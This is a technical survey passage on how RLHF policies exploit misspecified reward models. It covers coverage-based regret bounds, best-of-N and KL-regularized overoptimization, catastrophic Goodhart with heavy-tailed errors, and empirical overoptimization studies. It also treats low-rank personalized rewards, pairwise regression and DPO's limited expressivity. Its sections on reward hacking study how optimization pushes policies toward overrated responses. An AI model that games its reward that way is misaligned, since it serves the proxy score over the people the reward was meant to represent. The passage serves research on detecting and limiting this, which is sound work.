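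The factor √K comes from exploration. If a learner tries all K responses equally often, every policy's response coverage C(π) is at most K, so √C(π) is at most √K. A fixed log gives no such limit. Even with exploration, the bound is useful only when √(KB) is below 1, which for 1,000 candidate responses per prompt requires √B to be below about 0.03. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also construct problems where every policy the class can produce, and every mixture of those policies, loses at least a constant times √(KB) per round, so better data wouldn't help.

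Their simulation produces a cycle like the one in the length example, but here the learner has a good policy and then loses it. There are two actions and a context x drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. One action always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A linear model can't represent this step, but the best straight line still picks the right action for every x. The algorithm FALCON+, which assumes that the model is correct, finds this line in some periods and acts almost perfectly. It then sees each action almost only in contexts where that action is better, so the next fit leads to many mistakes. Those mistakes balance the data again. Average regret falls at first and later rises.

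Their remedy, Safe-FALCON, tracks a lower bound on the total reward it should have earned so far if misspecification were negligible. When the actual total falls below this bound, the algorithm stops updating and returns permanently to the earlier policy with the best guaranteed reward. It doesn't require B as an input.

For free text, K is so large that a bound containing √K is useless. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) replaces √K with smaller quantities. When the reward is linear for each prompt, with weights that may differ between prompts, the regret bound for a correct reward class contains d instead of K. Another version compares the learner only with policies that never give a response more than 1/h times its probability under a fixed base distribution. Its bound contains 1/h and does not depend on the number of responses. The restriction also limits the comparators'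 response coverage relative to the base distribution to at most 1/h. Qin and Zhang extend both versions to misspecified classes, but they measure the error uniformly over all prompts and responses, so a large error on a few rare prompts counts in full.

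## How optimization moves toward responses the reward model gets wrong

A reward model can be nearly right on average and still be badly wrong about the responses chosen by a policy that maximizes it. In a constructed example, every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives responses of one rare type with probability 0.001. The reward model scores this type at 1 and correctly scores everything else at 0. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √0.001, or about 0.03.

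Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1,000, the draw contains a response of the overrated type with probability 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%, and best-of-N then returns it. The average overestimate rises from 0.001 to 0.63, though the reward model is unchanged.

The KL-regularized policy multiplies the odds of the overrated type by exp(1/β), which gives it a probability of

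0.001 · exp(1/β) / (0.999 + 0.001 · exp(1/β)).

This is 0.7% at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. It reaches 50% near β = 0.145, where exp(1/β) = 999.

So far the mistake doesn't lower the true reward, because all responses are equally good. Now suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are better than the rest, with a true reward of 0.5, and that the reward model scores them correctly. The root-mean-square error is still 0.03.

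| N | Chance of returning the overrated type | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 239 | 21% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Small samples mostly help best-of-N find the better responses, which are ten times as common as the overrated ones. With large samples, both types are nearly always present, and best-of-N picks the overrated one. The reward model's score keeps rising with N, but the true reward peaks at N = 239.

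The KL-regularized policy does worse than best-of-N here. Its true reward peaks at 0.07, near β = 0.145. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, while the KL-regularized policy also depends on their size, and the overrated type's score is twice the better type's.

### Selecting for score selects for overestimation

Let h = r̂ − r* be the amount by which the reward model r̂ overestimates a response's true reward r*. Let Ĵ(π) be the objective the learner maximizes, with or without a KL penalty, and let J(π) be the same objective with the true reward. Any KL penalty cancels in Ĵ(π) − J(π), so the difference equals the average of h over the policy's responses.

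If π̂ maximizes Ĵ and π* maximizes J, then Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) and J(π*) ≥ J(π̂). Adding the two inequalities gives

(average of h under π̂) ≥ (average of h under π*).

The learned policy's average overestimation is therefore at least as large as that of the policy the true reward would have produced. By the earlier three-part split of regret, the learned policy's regret on J is at most the difference between these two averages. With a KL penalty, π̂(y | x) is exactly proportional to π*(y | x) · exp(h(x, y)/β), so π̂ is the ideal policy with extra weight on overestimated responses, and a smaller β increases that weight. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also describes RLHF as exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify a misaligned reward.

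Optimizing against the reward model does not necessarily lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the reward model overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N works as well as it would with the true reward. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, as selection increases, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

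Independent noise is also fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses whose score is s above average, the true reward is above average by

s · Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of any apparent gain is real. Selection then raises the true reward by less than it appears to but never lowers it, so a fall in true reward must come from some other kind of error.

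### Two bounds on the error a new policy meets

One bound uses response coverage. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on a policy's average residual applies to h in the same way, with the reference policy in place of the data policy:

|average of h under π| ≤ √C(π) · (root-mean-square of h under π_ref).

If the reward model is fit by least squares to unlimited data on the reference policy's responses, the last factor is ε_avg. In the rare-response example at β = 0.1, C(π) is about 915 and the bound is 0.957, which matches the actual average overestimate to three decimal places.

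Best-of-N can't give any response more than N times its reference probability, so its C(π) is at most N and its average error is at most √N · ε_avg. Huang and colleagues use this to derive a regret bound with two terms. The first grows like √N times the root-mean-square error. The second shrinks like C/N, where C is the response coverage of the comparator, because a larger sample is less likely to miss the good responses. With the best choice of N, regret is of order (C · error²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the range of the rewards. They also prove that on some problems best-of-N has regret at least this large for every N. Up to constants, an error of 0.03 can then lead to regret of 0.1.

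A lower bound also applies to every method that relies on a given reward model. For any coverage value C ≥ 16 that some policy attains, there is a problem where the method's regret against a policy with coverage at most C is at least √C/4 times the reward model's root-mean-square error. Penalizing the coverage C(π) directly, as chi-squared regularization does, achieves this rate up to a constant.

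Standard RLHF penalizes KL divergence instead, and KL divergence can be small when C(π) is huge. Bounding the error in terms of KL requires more information about h than its mean square. The starting point is a standard identity, which *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* uses to derive the KL-regularized policy. For any λ > 0, the largest value over all policies of

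λ · (average of h under π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

is the logarithm of the average of exp(λh) under the reference policy. Rearranging gives

average of h under π ≤ [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of exp(λh) under π_ref)] / λ.

The average of exp(λh) is called the exponential moment of the error. Large errors dominate this average even when they are rare, because the exponential grows so fast.

At β = 0.1, the policy in the rare-response example has a KL divergence of 6.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and setting λ = 1/β = 10 gives a bound of 0.957, which is again the actual value. If the errors had instead been normally distributed with mean zero and the same root-mean-square size, the best choice of λ would give

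(root-mean-square error) · √(2 · KL),

or 0.11. The two reward models have the same average error, but at the same distance from the reference policy, one can expose the policy to more than eight times as much overestimation as the other. Even a KL divergence of 1 nat is enough for a policy to give the overrated type 22% of the time.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL bound is useless when the errors are heavy-tailed, because the exponential moment is then infinite for every λ > 0. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every λ > 0, exp(λt) times the probability of exceeding t grows without limit as t increases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy tails can make KL regularization itself fail, not just the bound. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence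 from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose that, for responses drawn from the reference policy, the reward model's overestimate exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. One policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives only responses overrated by more than 1,000, which the reference policy gives with probability one in a billion. The first policy's average score is about 15 higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence is 0.15 nats. A second policy gives responses overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 times and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its average score rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but C(π) is about 100 million, compared with about 100,000 for the first policy.

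This doesn't work when the tails shrink exponentially. If the overestimate exceeds t with probability exp(−t), a gain of 10 from either threshold takes about 10 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity isn't heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can't change that quantity's average much. When the errors are heavy-tailed but the true reward isn't, a policy can therefore get a nearly unlimited score with a true reward no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

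The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The KL-regularized objective has no maximum in this case, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both grow, which might still allow the true reward to improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, because making the hacked responses more extreme then raises the score with less KL divergence than making good responses more common.

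They also have a positive result. If error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the KL-regularized policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The printed theorem omits independence, although the discussion says it is required, and the last step of the proof assumes the conclusion. A direct argument works when the tails are lighter than any exponential, as with a normal distribution. The policy weights each response by exp((true reward + error)/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β). With independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, so at any given β the policy gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model.

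Assuming that the error is independent of the true reward is a strong assumption, and assuming only that the error averages zero at every level of true reward can't replace it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always come from the noisy region, and selecting for them favours the top of that region, so the average true reward approaches 1 (not 0, the limit they give). If the noisy region were between −2 and −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than the average of 0 without selection. The errors are light-tailed in both versions.

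Misspecified linear rewards produce this kind of dependence. In the length example, the true reward is lowest at length 6, where the residual is −6.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models are heavy-tailed. The scores that the Starling 7B model gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found none that would make catastrophic Goodhart possible. Giving the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and 2024 models of this size may not be representative of current ones. Even light-tailed errors can lower the true reward if the errors depend on the true reward, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain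 why RLHF works as well as it does.

### When the error is small on every response

A uniform bound on the reward model's error is much more useful with a KL penalty than without one. If the reward model is within ε of the true reward on every response, the regret without the penalty can be as large as 2ε.

With regularization, the regret on the regularized objective is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Since π̂ is proportional to π* · exp(h/β), this divergence depends on how much h varies, and to leading order it is the variance of h under π* divided by 2β². An error between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε² under any policy, which leads to

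regret ≤ ε²/(2β).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.01, compared with 0.2 without regularization. The error enters squared because the objective is smooth and nearly flat around its best policy, so a small change in the policy barely lowers the objective. An unregularized learner can switch completely from one response to another because of a tiny difference in score. Regularization no longer improves the bound once β falls below ε/4, where the regularized bound exceeds the unregularized bound of 2ε.

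*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* proves a bound of this form for a learner that collects its own data over T rounds. Its total regret includes a misspecification term of order T · ε²/β, plus a term for learning the reward from noisy data. The algorithm adds a bonus to each estimate to avoid underestimating the true reward, then samples from the KL-regularized policy. The regret in a round is then at most the squared bonus divided by β, up to a constant. The bonus includes ε, which the algorithm needs as an input, so misspecification adds regret of order ε²/β in each round. For tasks with H steps, the corresponding total is H³ · T · ε²/β.

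The single-step misspecification term probably needs an extra factor of d, the number of features. When only one of k responses is good, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1/(2 · log(k)), a learner that hasn't found the good response loses about 1/2 per round, and finding it takes about k/2 rounds. The published term is only of order 2ε² · log(k) per round, which is close to zero for small ε. If k is large enough, the learning term becomes negligible over that many rounds, so it doesn't make up the difference. Multiplying the misspecification term by d resolves the conflict, because the nearly orthogonal features in this problem require dε² to be at least 8 · log(k). The offline argument also gives the corrected term, dε²/β, if the fit amplifies the error from ε to ε√d.

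These results are consistent with catastrophic Goodhart. A uniform error bound rules out heavy tails because no response has an error above ε, so the exponential moment is at most exp(λε). For heavy-tailed errors, ε is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The paper also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it leaves heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

The average error can't replace the uniform error here. In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, putting ε_avg into the formula would give 0.005, but the actual regularized regret is 0.64.

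### Overoptimization in experiments

Overoptimization means that the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured it at OpenAI in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

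The gold score rose and then fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves fit these formulas:

best-of-N: D · (a − b · D)

reinforcement learning: D · (a − b · log(D))

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at D = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for N up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N but reached a higher peak gold score, the opposite of the result in the constructed example above.

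They think most of the decline happens because optimization moves outside the range of the training data. Their illustration resembles the length example, in which a proxy keeps rewarding longer answers after length stops helping.

Two of their experiments give some evidence about whether the errors come from the model class or from limited data. One varied the proxy's size, which affects what it can represent. With 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. The other varied the number of comparisons, which affects how well the proxy learns what it can represent. With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Label noise can't explain the errors, because the labels always favored the response the gold model preferred.

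Approximation error and sampling error are still not fully separated, because a larger network also generalizes differently from the same data, and even 90,000 comparisons may leave sampling error. To isolate approximation error, an experiment would have to keep adding comparisons until the gold-score curve stopped changing. According to the formulas for misspecified linear rewards, some overoptimization would remain. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size and amount of data. This doesn't carry over to the rare-response example, where the error would barely affect the loss on held-out comparisons.

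In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

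Later experiments show the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In 2025, Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using the OASST reward model to pick among the samples. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising. Accuracy doesn't depend on another reward model, so the decline isn't an artefact of a simulated gold score.

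*Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of criteria. In a medical training run, the gold score on the HealthBench-Hard benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, reaching 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The decline was worst on tasks that differed from the training data. A fixed rubric isn't fitted to a sample of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct its omissions.

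Some studies identify which responses the reward model overrates. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *CriticHack* (2026) used the KL-regularized policy formula to predict which failures of a visual reward model would become more common when a robot policy was trained on it. It also found that ordinary accuracy figures could hide the model's errors on those outcomes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many more cases and describes the common mechanism as a push into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

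### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

Policy gradient training can take a long time to reach the responses that would maximize the score. It samples from the current policy and raises the probability of responses that score above average, so a response the policy almost never gives has little influence. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study this using exact gradients and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to normalization. They prove that errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses barely change the trained policy over a limited training time. But the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially with that time.

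Policy gradient training can be slow to start, as in the rare-response example. If the overrated type is treated as one response and everything else as another, with orthogonal features of length 1, continuous training without a KL penalty increases the probability q of the overrated response at a rate of 2q²(1 − q)². Starting from 0.001, q takes about 506 units of time to reach one half and stays below 1% for the first 452. The theorem guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points only up to time 0.53, so its bound is very loose here. Best-of-1,000 sampling finds the overrated type in most draws from the start.

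Shared features can remove this protection. By the same equations, training on one response also changes the probability of others with similar features. In the length example, when a linear policy raises the log-odds of length 2 against length 0, it raises the log-odds of length 6 against length 0 three times as much, even if it has never produced a response of length 6. Training can therefore move the policy toward an overrated response before the policy has sampled one.

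Errors that make a response look bad can also be harmless. Shang and colleagues show that responses scored below the starting policy's average generally don't gain probability, so misjudging how bad they are matters little unless one of them is actually the best response.

A reward model error can even speed up training when the best response is rare at the start and a mediocre one is common. With the true reward, the policy moves to the mediocre response first and can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time, because gradients almost vanish once a policy almost always gives the same response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score, the policy goes directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues show this with true rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Lowering the mediocre response's score from 0.8 to −1 made training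 much faster, especially when the best response started out very rare. The best response still has the highest score, so this kind of error only changes how quickly training reaches it.

A similar effect occurred in language models. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained to satisfy two constraints at once, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could teach both.

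They also trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. How often a reward model ranked responses correctly was a poor predictor of how much the true reward rose, with a correlation below 0.4 for every language model and negative for some. Ignoring mistakes in which the wrongly preferred response still scored below the policy's average usually improved the prediction. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't help consistently, so errors on those responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicted poorly in these experiments.

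## Low-rank rewards, prompt-only terms and the rewards a policy class can express

Low-rank reward models let rewards differ between users but assume that they differ in only a few ways. They risk leaving a residual confined to a few users, which barely changes the average error but can ruin the answers those users get. A residual can be very large and do no harm if it is the same for every response to a prompt.

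### Personal rewards from a few shared factors

Picture a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each prompt-response pair, where each entry is that user's reward for that pair. The matrix has rank B if B is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build a personalized reward model on this idea. The reward of user i is

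r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y),

where R(x, y) is a list of B basis rewards shared by all users, and w_i holds the user's own B weights. One basis reward might favour detail and another brevity. A matrix with a column for every possible text would be far too large to learn directly, so R is a function of a language model's features. In the simplest version it is a matrix with B rows times the frozen feature vector φ(x, y).

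Training fits R and all users' weights together by maximum likelihood, with a Bradley-Terry model for each user. For a new user, R stays frozen and only that user's weights are learned, which takes few comparisons. Bose and colleagues report that, on several preference datasets, this method makes better predictions for unseen users than earlier methods.

For that new user, the basis rewards are the feature map. The weights in LoRe can't be negative and must add up to 1, so realizability means that the user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards, which is a stricter condition than lying in their span. The predicted reward difference between two responses therefore always lies between the smallest and largest differences among the basis rewards. If every basis reward is higher for the same response, the model predicts that every user prefers that response.

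Other personalized models often have low rank without looking like it. PAL, a 2024 method that Bose and colleagues discuss, gives each user an ideal point z and scores a response by the squared distance between z and the response's representation f:

‖f − z‖² = ‖f‖² − 2 f · z + ‖z‖².

The last term is the same for all responses, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest has rank at most one more than the number of coordinates of z.

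### How small groups disappear

Suppose a reward matrix covers 1,000 users and 1,000 responses, and ten of the users value ten of the responses 2 higher than the shared factors predict. A model that omits this 10-by-10 block is wrong by 2 on 100 of the million entries, so its root-mean-square error is only √(100 × 4 / 1,000,000) = 0.02. The ten users choose one of these responses over an otherwise equal one 88% of the time, while the model predicts 50%. If the model gives them the other response, each of them loses 2, but the average loss over all users is only 0.02.

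A least-squares fit of limited rank keeps the factors with the largest singular values, which measure a factor's total size across the matrix. The block's singular value is 2 × √(10 × 10) = 20. A factor that moves every entry up or down by 0.03 has a singular value of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If that factor's signs balance within the block, the two factors don't overlap, and a fit with room for only one keeps the barely noticeable factor and drops the block.

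The logistic loss is even less favourable to the block. On randomly chosen comparisons, including the weak factor lowers the average loss more than three times as much as including the block, and collecting more comparisons doesn't change the ratio. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user before summing over users, which stops prolific annotators from dominating, but a group of ten users in a thousand still gets only 1% of the weight.

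Raising B allows more factors, but there may be many small groups. If the 1,000 users form 100 groups of ten, each with its own block of ten responses, a model that omits all the blocks has a root-mean-square error of only 0.2, yet it is wrong by 2 on ten responses for every user. Keeping all the blocks takes 100 factors.

Standard evaluations may miss this. The people in an offline dataset can't judge newly generated responses, so researchers usually rely on language-model judges. According to Bose and colleagues, these judges typically come from a single pooled reward and also undervalue minority preferences.

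### When the shared basis is only an estimate

Even if B is large enough, training gives only an estimate of the basis. In the version with frozen features, each user's reward is u · φ(x, y), and the vectors u of all users lie in a B-dimensional subspace. If the estimated subspace is slightly tilted from the true one, part of a new user's u lies outside it, and the weights can't match that part. This leaves a residual in the reward, which can reach 5 × sin(2°) ≈ 0.17 if u has length 5, the features have length 1 and the tilt is two degrees. The new user's problem is now a misspecified linear one with B features, so the error is multiplied by √B instead of √d.

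For example, suppose there are two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and the model has one factor. Every user's true reward is a multiple of φ₁, but φ₂ hardly varied in the pooled data, and noise led the model to fit the basis reward φ₁ + 0.1φ₂. A new user whose reward is exactly φ₁ compares responses that differ only in φ₁, so the user's fitted weight converges to 1. If two responses have the same φ₁ but one has a φ₂ that is higher by 10, the model wrongly predicts that its reward is higher by 1.

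More pooled data can correct the tilt, but the new user's own comparisons can't. No amount of data can recover a factor excluded by the choice of rank. As with any misspecified fit, the user's confidence set doesn't account for either error.

### Prompt-only terms cancel in comparisons

Raters may give higher scores to all answers to easier questions, which adds a term b(x) to the reward that depends only on the prompt x. This term cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and it doesn't change the optimal KL-regularized policy.

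But not all reward data are comparisons. Developers also have numerical ratings, verifier scores and value estimates from search, and they can fit either the scores or the differences between them. Lee and colleagues analyze this choice for N_x prompts with N_a scored responses each, or N = N_x · N_a scores in total. Pointwise regression fits the scores. Pairwise regression fits the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Their assumption is

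r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b(x),

where f* belongs to the reward class and b can be any function of the prompt.

Pointwise regression can fail badly under this assumption. In a rescaled version of an example from Lee and colleagues, two prompts are equally common, and the reward for response 1 is higher than the reward for response 2 by 1 on both prompts.

| | Score of response 1 | Score of response 2 | Share of response 1 in the data |
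|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 7 | 6 | 25% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

Response 1 has an average score of 2.5 and response 2 has 4.5, because response 2 mostly answers the prompt where all scores are high. (A hospital that takes the sickest patients can look worse than its rivals for the same reason.) The class contains two functions, neither of which depends on the prompt. One gives the responses the correct relative scores of 1 and 0, and the other gives them their averages, 2.5 and 4.5. The second has a mean squared error of 6.75 against 18 for the first, so pointwise regression chooses it and then picks the worse response every time. With 100 prompts this happens with a probability above 99.9%. Pairwise regression finds the correct function as soon as the data contain both responses to the same prompt. (The theorem in the main text states a regret that shrinks with N, but the proof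 establishes this constant one.)

The general bounds below omit constants. They limit the mean squared error of the fit after subtracting each prompt's average, so only errors that affect the choice between responses count.

| Class | Pointwise regression | Pairwise regression |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | ε_avg² + (F² + FR) · L/N_x + vL/N | F² · L/N_x + (v + FR) · L/N |
| Linear | ε_avg² + extra misfit terms + vd/N + R²α²d/N² | vd_c/N + R²α_c²d_c/N² |

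Here F is the largest value any function in the class takes, R is the largest possible score, v is the variance of the noise, and L is the logarithm of the number of functions divided by the failure probability. The dimension d_c is the number of feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt. The factor α measures how far the largest feature vector exceeds the typical one, and α_c measures the same for differences between feature vectors.

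Pairwise regression removes ε_avg² from both bounds. For finite classes it also divides the FR term by N instead of N_x, which makes that term 16 times smaller with 16 responses per prompt. This matters most when prompt-only terms make R much larger than F. The extra misfit terms in the linear bound shrink as prompts accumulate, but ε_avg² does not. (One equation in the paper divides it by N_x too, which the proof doesn't support.)

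### What differencing costs

For linear classes, neither pointwise nor pairwise regression is always better. Suppose the only feature is 1 for a common response and 2 for a rare one that makes up 1% of the data. Pointwise regression uses every score to estimate the feature's weight, while pairwise regression can use only pairs that contain both responses. If the reward is exactly linear, the pairwise estimate has about 100 times the variance of the pointwise one.

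Adding a constant b to every score leaves the pairwise estimate unchanged but shifts the pointwise weight by 0.98b. With 1,600 scores and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the two methods are about equally accurate when b is 0.13.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 200 contexts and eight scored actions in each. The actions were split into two halves, and the data policy favoured one of them. When it sampled the other half 2% of the time and there was no prompt-only term, pointwise regression had 0.004 lower regret than pairwise regression. Pairwise regression had 0.019 lower regret when the prompt-only term was half as large as the signal, and 0.25 lower when it was twice as large. When the data policy never sampled the other half, pointwise regression had at least 0.57 lower regret at every size of the prompt-only term, because the pairs contained no information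 about how the two halves differed.

Cross-validation on held-out score differences usually performed nearly as well as the better method, and it didn't require knowing in advance which method that was. It failed when the data contained no pairs across the halves, because the held-out data had no such pairs either.

In their experiment with frozen language-model features, they trained on 800 of the 1,000 prompts and chose responses for the other 200. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, pairwise regression had lower regret under all three reward models that supplied the scores. With 512, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. This is decent evidence for differencing when each prompt has many scores, but it doesn't show that prompt-only terms were the reason. The gaps in a test on 100 competition mathematics problems were too small to mean much, with 16 correct answers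 against 15 when the scorer was linear and 13 against 10 when it was a small neural network.

Differencing removes only the part of the residual that all responses to a prompt share. It does not remove the residual of −6 in the length example, which belongs to one response. Lee and colleagues prove that without their assumption, every learner has expected regret of at least (√C · ε_avg)/48 on some problem where the best policy has response coverage at most C. Pessimism about poorly covered responses matches this dependence up to a constant. The number of prompts in the hard problem may grow with N, so the result does not rule out eventually learning a fixed problem.

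### DPO can express only some rewards

Direct preference optimization relies on the same cancellation. Rearranging the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy π gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Comparisons remove the last term, so DPO can treat the first as the reward and train the policy directly on the preferences. This first term is called the policy's implicit reward. An unrestricted policy class can express every reward. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so its policies can express only a small subset of rewards. When the true reward is outside that subset, the implicit reward that DPO learns depends on the mix of response pairs in the data, as the linear fit did.

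The example by Gopalan and colleagues with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 shows what this does to the policy. The model has one parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 it is the reference policy. Their analysis is for large β, but the example is simple enough to solve exactly at β = 1 with unlimited data:

| Training | θ | Probability of the best response | Average true reward | Average after the KL penalty |
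|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only first against third | 1 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, only first against second | −0.5 | 51% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, only second against third | −2 | 87% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 66% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

Training only on first-against-third comparisons makes the policy worse than no training. The policy still predicts those comparisons perfectly, so testing it on held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Training only on second-against-third comparisons gives the highest average reward, but it moves the policy further than is optimal under the KL penalty.

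RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way, even with the same one-parameter policy. The policy could always stay at the reference, so if it moves away, the gain in average reward must be at least as large as the KL penalty. With DPO, the policy class also limits which rewards can be learned.

Earlier work argued that DPO needs a limit on how far any policy can raise a response's probability relative to the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues note that such a limit isn't sufficient, because their example satisfies it. The reference policy there chooses each response with probability 1/3, so no policy can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of 3.

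### Adding the missing rewards back

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, based on what happens close to the reference policy. There the implicit reward is approximately linear in the change of the parameters, and its features are the gradients of log π_ref(y | x), which say how each parameter affects the probability of a response. The RLHF solution depends on the true reward only through

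average over π_ref of r*(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x).

Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy, even if they differ on many responses. AuxDPO therefore adds an auxiliary reward δ(x, y) to the implicit one and requires δ to contribute nothing to this average. This lets δ fit comparisons that the policy cannot, without changing the policy.

In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the requirement is that δ be equal for the first two responses. The true reward then splits into

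(1, 2, 0) = (−½, ½, 0) + (3/2, 3/2, 0).

The policy can express the first part, and δ accounts for the second. If the data connect all three responses, AuxDPO gives θ = −1/(2β) for any mix of pairs. At β = 10 this is −0.05, close to the RLHF solution of −0.053. At β = 1 it is −0.5, while the RLHF solution is −1.0, because the approximation holds only near the reference policy.

The extra freedom from δ adds a coverage requirement. If the data only compare the first response with the third, δ can explain the comparisons for any θ, so the data no longer determine AuxDPO's policy. DPO learns a wrong policy from the same data.

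The implementation of AuxDPO on language models also differs from the setting of the theorem. In the theorem, δ can vary over all possible prompt-response pairs, which far outnumber the parameters. The implementation has one δ for each response in the data, and there may be fewer responses than parameters. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 meets the requirement exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact requirement with a penalty on each batch and keep δ from shrinking to zero.

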